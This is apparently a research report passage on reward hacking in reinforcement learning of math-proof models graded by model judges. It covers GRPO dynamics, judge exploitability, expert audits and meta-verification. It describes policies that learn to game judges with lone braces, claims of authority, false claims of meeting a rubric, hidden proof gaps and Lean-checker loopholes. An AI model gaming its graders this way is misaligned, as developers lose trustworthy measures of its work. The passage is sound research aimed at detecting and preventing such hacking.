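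Testing the judge alone is still useful. Lyu and colleagues found that the judge's acceptance rate scored 0.937 at separating exploited patterns from the rest, compared with 0.974 for exposure. On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Exposure also predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In one of the two runs above, the policy began exploiting the claim about unspecified theorems 20 steps after it began exploiting the claim of authority, and by step 300 the newer pattern had replaced the older one. Once most answers in a group use a pattern that passes 61% of the time, a pattern that passes 90% of the time earns more reward than the group average. Blocking the first exploit may therefore only lead the policy to another.

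### Why hard problems matter

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues trained on a hard set of problems, each of which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and an easy set, each of which it had solved five to seven times. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set. In 7 pairs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard set but not the easy one, and the reverse never happened.

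The judges accepted the faulty patterns at the same rate on both sets, 14.7%. But GRPO gives an accepted answer more weight when few others in its group pass, as the earlier examples showed. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of

> √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If it accepts one answer, q is 1/8 and the advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, the advantage is 0.54. (The earlier figure of 2.65 for one accepted proof in eight comes from dividing by n instead of n − 1 in the standard deviation.)

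The average acceptance rate also decides whether a pattern gains anything. In units of the group's standard deviation, a pattern that the judge accepts with probability a has an average advantage of about

> (a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For example, the claim of authority (a = 0.61) gains on hard problems and loses slightly on easy ones, even with the same judge. The judges at first accepted about 21% of all answers on hard problems, which gives an advantage of +0.98, and about 65% on easy problems, which gives −0.08.

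Lyu and colleagues calculate that with Dr. GRPO, an accepted answer would still count about twice as much on hard problems. The two sets also came from different sources, which could explain part of the result, though the calculation is consistent with the result.

### How a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit

Two of Lyu and colleagues' judges are closely related. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. Fine-tuning worked, at least by the usual test:

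| | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| Accepts a lone brace | 13% | 63% |
| Accepts "Thought process:" | 37% | 61% |
| Hard-problem runs with exploitation | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The accuracy test used ordinary answers from the policy, half right and half wrong. Lone braces are so rare among these that the judge's score would barely change if it accepted all of them. In training, the policy can produce them more and more often, so the judge grades answers of a kind that hardly appeared in its test.

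A judge's accuracy is more informative when the test contains the kind of mistake that training will encourage. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school word problems, using judges that saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. Across 12 policy-judge pairings, judges that were better at separating right from wrong solutions at the start were generally fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69).

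The two results are compatible because the policies learned different things. Wang's policies produced fluent solutions with a wrong set-up or an arithmetic slip, the same kind of mistakes as in the initial test. One solution gives the sum of 5, 8 and 28 pictures as 31 instead of 41. Every other line is correct, and the strongest of the Qwen judges accepted it. Wang's judges were also general-purpose models that had not been fine-tuned to check answers.

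### Judge strength and the gap between judge and policy

Wang mainly asked whether exploitation depends on the judge itself or on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. If it depends on the capability gap, a wider gap should delay exploitation.

One comparison goes against this. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion judge had a wider gap than a 1.5-billion policy with a 7-billion judge, but exploitation began about 3.5 times sooner. Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less deeply, but size was a poor guide across families. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Wang's measure of how deeply the judge was fooled, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

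Twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Wang's experiment therefore does not show what happens when the judge is clearly weaker than the policy, which could easily occur when developers train their strongest model.

### Whether quality rises with the grade

Wang also tested the fourth premise by checking the policies' answers against the correct ones. These are some of the results for the 0.5-billion policy on unseen problems:

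| Judge | Accepted by the judge, before → after | Actually correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings, while acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. To check whether the policies could learn much from this training even without judge errors, Wang trained them again with correct grades. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges' errors seem to have held it back. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy showed no clear gain even with correct grades. Its flat accuracy with the best judge may come from the short training run, although that wouldn't explain the falls in the table.

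Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, also trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school problems, with a judge that saw the true answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. They compared three ways of training. One used only the judge's score. Another added a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. The third used gradient regularization, which in effect changes the goal of training to

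> average judge score − γ × (size of the gradient)²

The gradient measures how sharply the score changes when the policy changes slightly, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues reason that an exploit often sits on a narrow peak, where a particular arrangement of symbols earns a high score but similar answers don't. Correctness shouldn't change so abruptly between answers that mean nearly the same thing. The penalty steers training toward flatter regions, where the judge's scores are more likely to be accurate.

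| Training | Accuracy, 0.5-billion policy | Accuracy, 1.5-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge's score only | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge with KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge with gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Program that checks the answer, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without a penalty, the policy produced many brackets and made-up HTML tags while the judge's score rose sharply. The larger policy lost almost all its accuracy, which is reward hacking under any of the definitions. The smaller policy ended with higher accuracy than it started with, so its behavior would not count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. However, it reached less than half the accuracy it achieved with a correct checker.

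Gradient regularization recovered much of the loss, but both policies still did worse than with the checking program. It also relies on exploits being narrow. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a judge may have broad regions where it is consistently wrong, and that the method could then make reward hacking worse. This is a serious concern for proofs, because a judge that overlooks a missing step, such as showing that a shortest curve exists, will probably overlook it in many wordings. Gradient regularization seems better suited to exploits that are strange strings of symbols than to plausible gaps in an argument.

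### From short answers to long proofs

Lyu and colleagues, Wang, and Ackermann and colleagues trained policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters on math problems with known answers, so applying their results to long proofs by stronger models is an extrapolation. Training runs on proofs provide more direct evidence. Judges that apply rubrics in medicine, science and writing raise similar problems.

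The first premise is well supported for proofs, since even the strictest judge in VerifierBench accepted more than a quarter of the invalid ones. The second is probably easier to satisfy than in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, because a policy doesn't have to be taught to leave gaps in proofs. If a batch contains 1,024 proofs, as in Qu and colleagues' training, and one in ten skips a necessary argument, a judge that misses a quarter of these rewards about 26 of them. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the policy exploited patterns with an exposure as low as 1.92 in a batch of 256, equivalent to about 7.7 in a batch of 1,024.

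That comparison is rough because logical gaps differ from proof to proof. A lone brace is the same string on every problem, so each reward strengthens the same output. To exploit gaps, the policy would have to learn something more general, such as asserting the hardest step without proving it. Rewards for different gaps might add up to such a habit, or the gaps might be too varied for the rewards to reinforce much.

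Exposure is also harder to measure for proofs. Lyu and colleagues used simple text rules to count their patterns, but no such rule can find a missing argument. Experts would have to read a sample of the policy's proofs, sort the faults by type and check which ones the judge passed. They would have to repeat this during training, because a policy that starts with obvious mistakes may later make subtler ones that the judge misses more often.

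## Evidence of reward hacking in proof training

Developers can check for reward hacking by comparing the policy before and after training. Both versions write proofs for the same problems, none of which were used in training, and the training judge and human experts grade every proof. If the judge's average grade rises and the experts' average doesn't, the policy has learned to earn higher grades from the judge without writing better proofs.

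The experts should not know which copy wrote a proof or what grade the judge gave it. An expert who has seen a grade of 7 may read a long calculation less carefully.

Growth in the gap between the judge's and the experts' grades during training is better evidence of reward hacking than the gap's final size. Suppose the judge's average rises from 3.0 to 5.0 while the experts' average rises from 2.5 to 2.7. The judge was already 0.5 points too generous before training, which is ordinary grading error, and is 2.3 points too generous by the end. Only the increase of 1.8 points is evidence of hacking. Lyu and colleagues likewise counted only the rise in accepted wrong answers since the start of training.

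The gap can also grow without reward hacking. ProofGrader made larger errors on proofs by stronger models, so a judge may become less accurate because the policy has improved and its mistakes are subtler. Developers could check this by having the judge grade equally good proofs, as rated by experts, from a model that never trained on its grades. If the judge overrates only the trained policy's proofs, training has probably led the policy to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

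### Why a second judge is not enough

Expert grading is slow, so developers often use a second language model instead. If its grades rise along with the training judge's, the policy is doing more than exploiting a quirk of that judge. But both models can miss the same gap in a proof, so both sets of grades can rise even if the proofs have not improved.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) could compare model grades with official ones. They used reinforcement learning to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large NVIDIA model, on 9,597 proof problems. The training reward rose quickly, and so did the grades GPT-5.5 gave to proofs for 133 other problems.

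The trained model and two other versions of Nemotron then entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad as a single system. Its internal judges estimated its score at about 32 out of 42. After the contest, a jury of three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) graded the proofs and also gave them about 32, but the official graders gave them 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, which received two points in total from the official graders, one for each problem, and about four from the models. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a "shared blind spot".

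Two points out of 42 is a small error, and everyone gave the other four solutions full marks. But GPT-5.5 was on the jury that overestimated the score, so the rising grades it gave during training are weaker evidence of better proofs than they first appear. The contest result isn't evidence of reward hacking either, because only one of the three versions came from reinforcement learning, and nobody measured how much the jury would have overrated its proofs before that training.

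Judges from other companies do catch some errors. On 30 practice problems, the system's internal judges unanimously accepted 25 proofs. The outside jury gave 23 of them full marks, one 6 points, and one 0. The proof that scored 0 relied on a false symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion, yet all three versions of Nemotron had given it full marks in all eight of their gradings.

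The jury also graded each version's work on the practice problems when that version ran alone. The original model scored 162 out of 210, and the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 180. This suggests a real improvement, but each version also checked and revised its own proofs, so better checking may account for some of the gain.

A judge closely related to the policy may be a poorer substitute for experts. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale grade DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for 30 advanced Olympiad problems. It gave an average grade of 73.8%, while human experts gave 61.9%. The two DeepSeek models may share errors, or the judge may be lenient with every model's proofs.

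### What the expert found in QED-Nano's proofs

Qu and colleagues first trained QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion parameters, to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on grades from GPT-OSS-20B, which followed a marking scheme for each problem. Gemini 3 Pro graded the finished model's proofs.

An experienced evaluator from Qu and colleagues' team also read some of the proofs and compared their own grades with Gemini 3 Pro's. The evaluator agreed with the model's grades on most problems, although these were sometimes slightly too generous. The team reports "no clear evidence of reward hacking" against Gemini 3 Pro.

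The published notes cover 14 problems. The evaluator graded two proofs for each, one that QED-Nano wrote directly and one from a longer procedure in which it checks and revises its own work. The notes describe the machine's grade, or the marking scheme behind it, as too generous for nine of the 28 proofs and too harsh for none. Most of the differences look small. For example, Gemini gave 6 points to a proof that missed some valid cases, and the evaluator gave it 4.

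The large exception was Problem 2 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that a certain line is tangent to a circle. The longer procedure produced a page-long coordinate calculation. Gemini gave it 7 points, and the evaluator gave it 0. The proof uses D first for a point and then for the constant γ² + Δ², but later treats D² as equal to γ² + Δ². It also contains another wrong formula and skips major calculations, including algebra it describes as straightforward but lengthy.

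Qu and colleagues don't consider this deliberate reward hacking, because other models often tried similar calculations on the same problem. That is a good reason to doubt that this training run taught QED-Nano the approach. But reward hacking doesn't have to be deliberate, and a judge that can't follow long algebra could reinforce the approach even if training didn't introduce it.

Yang and colleagues' model also used coordinates, and they feared that a human expert would struggle to verify every step, so they used a language model's grade instead. That grade, 7 points, counted toward the model's reported score of 35 out of 42. Long calculations can therefore weaken human checking as well as grading by a language model.

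According to the notes, QED-Nano's evaluator simply trusted the machine's verdict on one coordinate proof because the derivation was so complex. The grading was also not blind, because the evaluator could see which model had written each proof and the machine's verdict on it.

The check has two further weaknesses as a test for reward hacking. It compares the evaluator with Gemini 3 Pro, although QED-Nano trained on GPT-OSS-20B's grades and would most likely have learned to exploit that judge's errors. It also has no expert grades for the model just before reinforcement learning. The evaluator did grade the original model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on five of the problems. The original model scored 10 out of 35 and QED-Nano scored 12. The gap was small partly because QED-Nano got stuck repeating itself on a problem the original model solved. Five problems are far too few to show whether the proofs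 improved.

Even 28 proofs reveal little about false acceptances, which can occur only among proofs that the machine passes. The evaluator gave full marks to just eight, so the machine probably gave full marks to about ten. Suppose 10% of the proofs a judge accepts are invalid before training and 25% afterward. Experts would need to read about 100 accepted proofs from each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual significance level. The check could have revealed a crude exploit that appeared in most of QED-Nano's proofs, but not a moderate increase in hidden gaps.

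### Better mathematics or a closer fit to the grading

QED-Nano's test scores show which gains came from each stage of training. Gemini 3 Pro grades the proofs in the first two tests, and the third test has 400 problems with final answers.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
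| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

Imitation nearly doubled the score on IMO-ProofBench, and reinforcement learning then changed it by only half a point. On ProofBench, reinforcement learning added 11.6 points. The reported spread of the proof scores is as high as 3.4 points, so reinforcement learning could have slightly improved or worsened performance on IMO-ProofBench, but the gain on ProofBench is probably real.

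One explanation is that QED-Nano learned to fit a particular style of grading. Its training used marking schemes made with the method that Ma and colleagues developed for ProofBench. The judge's prompt came from the same work and included an instruction to penalize proofs that omitted a step in the scheme. A policy trained this way could learn to write out the kinds of steps that such schemes usually list. This would help more on ProofBench than on IMO-ProofBench, which has its own grading prompt, and the scores fit this pattern. Writing out necessary steps would be a real improvement, so this would be reward hacking only if the model learned to mention steps without proving them.

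The results on final-answer problems support a more favorable explanation. Reinforcement learning raised QED-Nano's score on them by 10 points, although the model hadn't trained on problems of this kind and a well-organized proof gets no credit if the final answer is wrong. By contrast, the judge that Mahdavi and colleagues trained became better at grading proofs but hardly any better at telling right final answers from wrong ones. They suspect that it had mainly learned to notice faults of style such as missing justifications.

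Some of QED-Nano's improvement may come from finishing more of its responses. After imitation training, the model often rambled or repeated itself until it reached the length limit, especially when it couldn't find a proof. Early in reinforcement learning, around 60% of its responses exceeded the limit, but further training shortened them. A model that finishes more often will give more correct answers even if its mathematics is no better. This could explain part of the gain on two of the tests, but not the flat score on IMO-ProofBench.

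In earlier runs without the imitation stage, scores on both proof tests rose during reinforcement learning, so it can help with IMO-ProofBench. The score may have stayed flat in this run because imitation had already taught QED-Nano most of what it would otherwise have learned from the grades.

The 10-point gain on final answers makes it unlikely that QED-Nano learned only how to get higher scores from its judge, but it doesn't show how much of the 11.6-point gain on ProofBench reflects more valid proofs. Blind expert grades for QED-Nano's ProofBench solutions from before and after reinforcement learning would measure that directly. Neither Qu and colleagues nor Moshkov and colleagues report such a comparison for their training runs.

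### Length, padding and hidden gaps

Without expert grades, developers can look for common side effects of reward hacking, such as longer answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers from policies trained on medical questions grew to 4.1 times their original length with a weak judge and 2.8 times with a strong one. For science questions, the figures were 2.4 and 1.6. Because answers grew with both judges, a longer answer does not prove an exploit, and the paper concludes that length does not explain why the runs with weak judges had worse results.

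Length is equally ambiguous evidence of reward hacking in proof training. Qu and colleagues saw responses grow when training started from the original model and shrink when it started from the long-winded model trained by imitation. Yang and colleagues' expert, a former Olympiad gold medalist, found that some of Nemotron-Cascade 2's proofs were longer than necessary and included superfluous steps. But that model learned to write proofs by imitation, not from a judge's grades, so it may have copied the padding from its teacher.

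Hidden gaps are more serious than padding. One QED-Nano proof, produced by the procedure that checks and revises its own work, needs arctanh to be convex between −1 and 1, which means its second derivative can't be negative there. The proof computes the first derivative, 1/(1 − x²), which is positive throughout the interval, and calls it the second derivative. The real second derivative, 2x/(1 − x²)², is negative when x is negative, so the claim is false. QED-Nano's own checks missed the error, and the evaluator gave the proof 0. A policy could gain reward from errors like this if the training judge missed them too, but one example can't show whether training made them more common.

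Training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading open-ended answers, provides a clearer case of exploitation. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when its response lacked the derivation or explanation the task requested. The judge often rewarded these claims. When a judge regraded the responses with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.40. Shao and colleagues noticed that their proof-writing model similarly tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate judge found faults.

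The regrading relied on a language model, but it had an advantage over an ordinary second grading because the researchers already knew which exploit to look for. Describing an error in the grading instructions can eliminate it even when two graders would otherwise share it, but only if someone has already found the exploit.

*H²R* (2026) studies training on mathematical problems, including some proof-style questions. It measures a "reward-hacking rate", the share of incorrect responses that still receive a high score for their reasoning. By this report's criterion, that is a rate of grading errors, and it is evidence of reward hacking only if training makes it rise. People also audited a subset of the responses blind, including extra cases where the study's automated judges disagreed. Checking these disagreements is a sensible way to look for mistakes, but it can't reveal an error that every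 judge makes.

Developers have confirmed reward hacking in training on formal proofs, which they can check more thoroughly than written ones. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that a policy learned to exploit loopholes in the software that evaluated its Lean proofs. The developers wrote a stricter checker and resumed training from step 80. They then had the exploiting version from step 100 and the repaired version from step 96 write proofs for 1,024 training problems. The exploiting version was good at producing fake proofs that passed the original evaluation, while the repaired version produced a higher share of valid proofs. With written proofs, experts would have to identify the fake ones by hand.

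### Choosing among 16 proofs

A judge can also be tested with less compute, without training a model, by having it choose the best of several proofs. In the experiment described earlier, Ma and colleagues had ProofGrader choose among 16 proofs by o3 for each of 29 problems. Its choices closed 78% of the gap in quality between the proofs chosen by a pass/fail judge and those chosen by experts.

Ma and colleagues also varied the number of candidate proofs. As the number grew, ProofGrader's choices kept improving and stayed close to the experts', while some methods that compared proofs in pairs began to choose worse proofs. A larger pool contains more good proofs, but it is also more likely to contain one that the judge badly overrates.

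Ma and colleagues present this as a test of whether ProofGrader could supply rewards for training. It is relevant because GRPO also depends on ranking proofs of the same problem. But choosing among 16 proofs puts much less pressure on the judge than training does, because the choice doesn't change how the model writes. If a share p of the model's proofs contain a faulty pattern, the chance that at least one of 16 contains it is

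> 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

This is the upper limit on how often the pattern can win, even if the judge always picks it over everything else. For a pattern that appears in one proof in a thousand, the limit is about 1.6%. The experiment would probably miss such a pattern, since there is a 63% chance that none of the 464 proofs would contain it.

In training, the same pattern would appear about once in each batch of 1,024 proofs, and every reward would make it more likely in later batches. If each update raised the odds of the pattern by 5%, its share would grow from 0.1% to about 95% after 200 updates. The 5% is invented, but the example shows how a fault too rare to affect the choice among 16 proofs could appear in most proofs by the end of training.

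o3, which wrote the 464 proofs, had also never trained on ProofGrader's grades, so the proofs contain its ordinary mistakes. A harder test would first train a policy on those grades, then have ProofGrader and blinded experts choose among its proofs.

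## Checking the judge's reasons and grading a proof many times

A judge can give the right grade for the wrong reason. Suppose a judge fails the circular proof of the odd-number formula because "the proof never checks n = 1". The proof deserves to fail, but it does check n = 1, and the judge has missed the circular step.

The policy receives only the grade, so this mistake does no immediate harm. But a judge that wrongly reports a missing base case here may do the same with a valid proof, and it may pass the next circular proof it grades. If the policy also uses the judge's comments to revise its work, it will try to fix the wrong step.

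### Rewarding a judge for finding real faults

Shao and colleagues dealt with this problem when they trained the judge for DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a DeepSeek model write and refine proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of them at 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for coming close to the expert's score:

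> R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s′ is the judge's score and s is the expert's. They multiplied this by R_format, which is 1 if the judge's report has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

The judge's reasons don't affect this reward. A judge that gives a flawed proof the right score gets the full reward even if it invented every fault it lists.

Shao and colleagues' solution is meta-verification, in which a second model checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Experts rated a set of the judge's reports to provide training data for this meta-verifier. A report gets 0 if all its faults are invented and 0.5 if some are. If all its faults are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't match the faults. The judge's reward then becomes

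> R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score can't make up for invented faults. Here are the rewards for a proof that the experts scored 0, assuming the layout is correct and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes:

| Judge's report | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault, score 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One real and one invented fault, score 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
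| Invented fault only, score 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No fault, score 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The meta-verifier gives the last report full marks because it is instructed to accept any report that finds no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. Meta-verification therefore catches invented faults but not missed ones. Only the comparison with the expert's score penalizes a judge for missing a fault.

With the new reward, the average quality rating of the judge's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for testing, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these ratings, so the ratings would also have risen if the judge had merely learned to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly. Experts could test this by rating reports from before and after training without knowing which were which.

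### Rewarding a policy for assessing itself accurately

Shao and colleagues also wanted the policy to recognize faults in its own proofs. It could improve a proof after the judge pointed out faults, but it tended to call its own proofs correct. One likely reason is that its reward had depended only on the proof's grade, so calling a bad proof correct didn't lower the reward.

They changed the reward to include the self-assessment:

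> R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z), where R_Z = R_score(s′, s) × R_meta

R_Y is the judge's grade for the proof, also written s. The policy's grade for its own proof is s′, and R_meta is the meta-verification score of its self-assessment. Assuming that any faults the policy reports are real, the rewards are:

| Proof | Judge's grade | Policy's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
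| Invalid, and the judge finds the fault | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Invalid, and the judge finds the fault | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Invalid, but the judge misses the fault | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Invalid, but the judge misses the fault | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

Admitting a fault raises the reward from 0 to 0.24 if the judge has found the fault, but lowers it from 1.00 to 0.76 if the judge has missed it. The formula rewards agreement with the judge, so it encourages honesty only when the judge is right. The policy's prompt includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know", but the developers would not know about a fault the judge missed.

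### Replacing the experts who label proofs

As the policy improved, its faults became subtler and experts took longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labeling:

1. The judge grades each new proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each report of a fault m times. The report counts as confirmed if most of these checks support it.
3. If at least k of the reports with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score as its label. If no report identifies a genuine fault, the label is 1. The developers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

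This procedure works well against random oversights. If a judge has an independent 70% chance of missing a gap in each grading, the chance that it misses the gap in all 16 gradings is 0.3%. But if the judge always misses that kind of gap, the procedure labels the proof 1. In the next round of training, the judge would lose reward for objecting to the gap, which would reinforce its tendency to miss such gaps.

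Automatic labels replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but they give no figure. They argue, plausibly, that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, but the meta-verifier can't confirm a fault that no report mentions.

### What stops the judge from gaming the meta-verifier

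The judge trains on the meta-verifier's ratings just as a policy trains on a judge's grades, so it can learn to exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes. Expert scores limit this because a persuasive report with the wrong score still loses reward. But once automatic labels replace expert scores, both terms of the judge's reward depend on the same pair of models.

*Grading the Graders* (2026) argues that a judge's reliability depends on how independent the material it checks against is. In every failure it catalogs, that material was at fault, not the judge. One judge passed all 42 of its unit tests, but the model it was checking had given it the wrong subproblems. Another judge had to verify a condition that the model under test had written. Automatic labeling creates a similar dependence because the judge's reports help determine its own training labels.

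Kong and colleagues give their meta-verifier more independent evidence by supplying the experts' notes on each proof. They instruct it to treat the notes as the truth and not to grade the proof again. It only decides whether the judge objected to the same step as the experts, for the same reason. Because the notes show where the real faults are, an invented one should be harder to pass off. The meta-verifier's ratings agreed with experts' 96.7% of the time.

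But this method needs expert notes for every proof, so it can't label new proofs automatically. It also treats a real fault as invented if the experts overlooked it. It is more lenient than Shao and colleagues' formula when the verdict is right but the reason is wrong. The judge gets 1 for fully matching the notes, 0.75 for finding the main fault without fully matching them, 0.5 for a poor match, and 0 for the wrong verdict, so rejecting an invalid proof for an invented reason still earns half the reward.

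### How often a correct rejection has a poor reason

Kong and colleagues used the same scale to test judges on VerifierBench. Checking the judges' reasons as well as their verdicts lowered their average score on invalid proofs by 12.3 points. The last column below is the second score divided by the first, roughly the average quality of a judge's reasons when it correctly rejects a proof.

| Judge | Verdict only | Reasons checked | Quality per correct rejection |
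|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3% | 55.1% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 0.79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 51.5% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 0.92 |

The reason-checked score counts a rejection as half even when the judge's reasons match the notes poorly, so it is not the share of proofs that the judge rejected for the right reason. An average of 0.75 could mean that GPT-5.5-xhigh nearly always found the main fault but missed smaller ones, or that half its rejections matched the notes fully and the other half matched them poorly.

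Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer invalid proofs, but its reasons matched the experts' notes most closely. It may have objected mainly to faults that were easy to identify.

### What training teaches a judge

Kong and colleagues trained a judge of their own, starting from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, and tested each stage on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training:

| Stage | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
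|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More difficult examples added | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired valid proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepts only if all eight gradings accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge reject more proofs, including valid ones. Rewarding good reasons instead of verdicts alone improved accuracy on both valid and invalid proofs, but the 4.8-point gain on invalid proofs represents fewer than five of the 94 proofs. The largest improvement came after Kong and colleagues added the repaired proofs. The judge then did better than the original model on both valid and invalid proofs, so it had not just become stricter.

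The final version also did better than GPT-5.5-xhigh, which accepted 63.2% of the valid proofs in this set and rejected 80.0% of the invalid ones. Some of that advantage may come from the training data, which contained many proofs of problems from the same benchmark suite.

Mahdavi and colleagues found less improvement when they trained a Qwen3 judge only to match expert verdicts. The judge became stricter but not much better at telling right final answers from wrong ones. A comparison with an untrained judge supports this interpretation. In the table, "precision" is the share of accepted proofs or solutions that are correct.

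| Judge | Precision on proofs | Precision on final answers | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, milder prompt | 22.9% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Untrained, stricter prompt | 57.6% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| Trained, milder prompt | 54.0% | 62.6% | 17.2% |

Changing the prompt had almost the same effect as training. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that training mainly calibrated the judge and did little to improve its mathematical reasoning. They expect a larger gain to require more training and harder proofs.

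Ospanov and colleagues also trained judges on synthetic flawed solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 planted faults in each solution to match a target grade, then criticized and revised it until it matched that grade. Before training, Qwen3.5-27B gave grades 3.4 points too low on average when grading blind. After training, its grades were 0.2 points too high on average, but they still agreed with expert grades little better than chance, with kappa rising only from −0.11 to 0.06.

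Training improved kappa more with a reference solution and marking scheme, from 0.36 to 0.47 for the same model and from 0.02 to 0.35 for Qwen3.5-9B. However, the synthetic data covered the six problems in Trojan-Bench, so the judges may have done well partly because they were trained on those problems.

Recalibrating a judge can help when its grade is used to accept or reject a single proof. It helps less with GRPO, where raising or lowering all grades for a problem by the same amount has no effect.

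### Averages, medians and majority votes

Instead of training a judge, developers can have it grade each proof several times and combine the results. Suppose five gradings of a proof give 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, and only the grading that gave the 2 noticed a fatal gap. The average is 6, which partly reflects the low grade, but the median and the most common grade are both 7, as they would be if no grading had noticed the gap.

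Ma and colleagues compared these methods using five gradings of each proof by o3. A lower error and a higher Kendall's tau are better.

| Method | Average error in points | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Single grading (average of five runs) | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Median | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Most common grade | 0.93 | 0.52 |

The average gave the best ranking, perhaps because fractional grades produce fewer ties, so it may be a better choice for GRPO than ProofGrader's median. All the gains are modest. Repeated grading reduces random variation but can't correct a mistake that appears in every run.

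Asking o3 to review its own grade didn't help much either. Its average error fell from 1.11 to 1.06 after it criticized its first assessment. A final verdict based on the assessment and the criticism left the error at 1.06 and made the ranking worse.

### Arguing for every possible grade

Ospanov and colleagues' MABGrader also calls the model repeatedly, but it treats grading as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many plays on the others. Here the slot machines are the eight possible grades, from 0 to 7.

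The model first writes a justification for each grade. It then acts as an arbiter and rates how fair a grade is from 1 to 5, which MABGrader converts to a scale from 0 to 1. After rating every grade once, it chooses the next grade to examine by finding the largest value of

> average rating + c × √(2 ln t / N)

Here t is the round number, N is the number of times the arbiter has rated that grade, and c is 0.25 in the main experiments. The second term raises the value of grades with few ratings, so MABGrader is more likely to examine them again. Suppose that by round 10 the arbiter has rated grade 3 twice, with an average of 0.625, and grade 7 once, at 0.5. Their values are 1.00 and 1.04, so MABGrader examines grade 7 next despite its lower average.

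Ospanov and colleagues compared this with taking the most common of 16 grades, using ProofGrader's prompt:

| Model | Kappa, most common grade | Kappa, MABGrader | Bias, most common grade | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |

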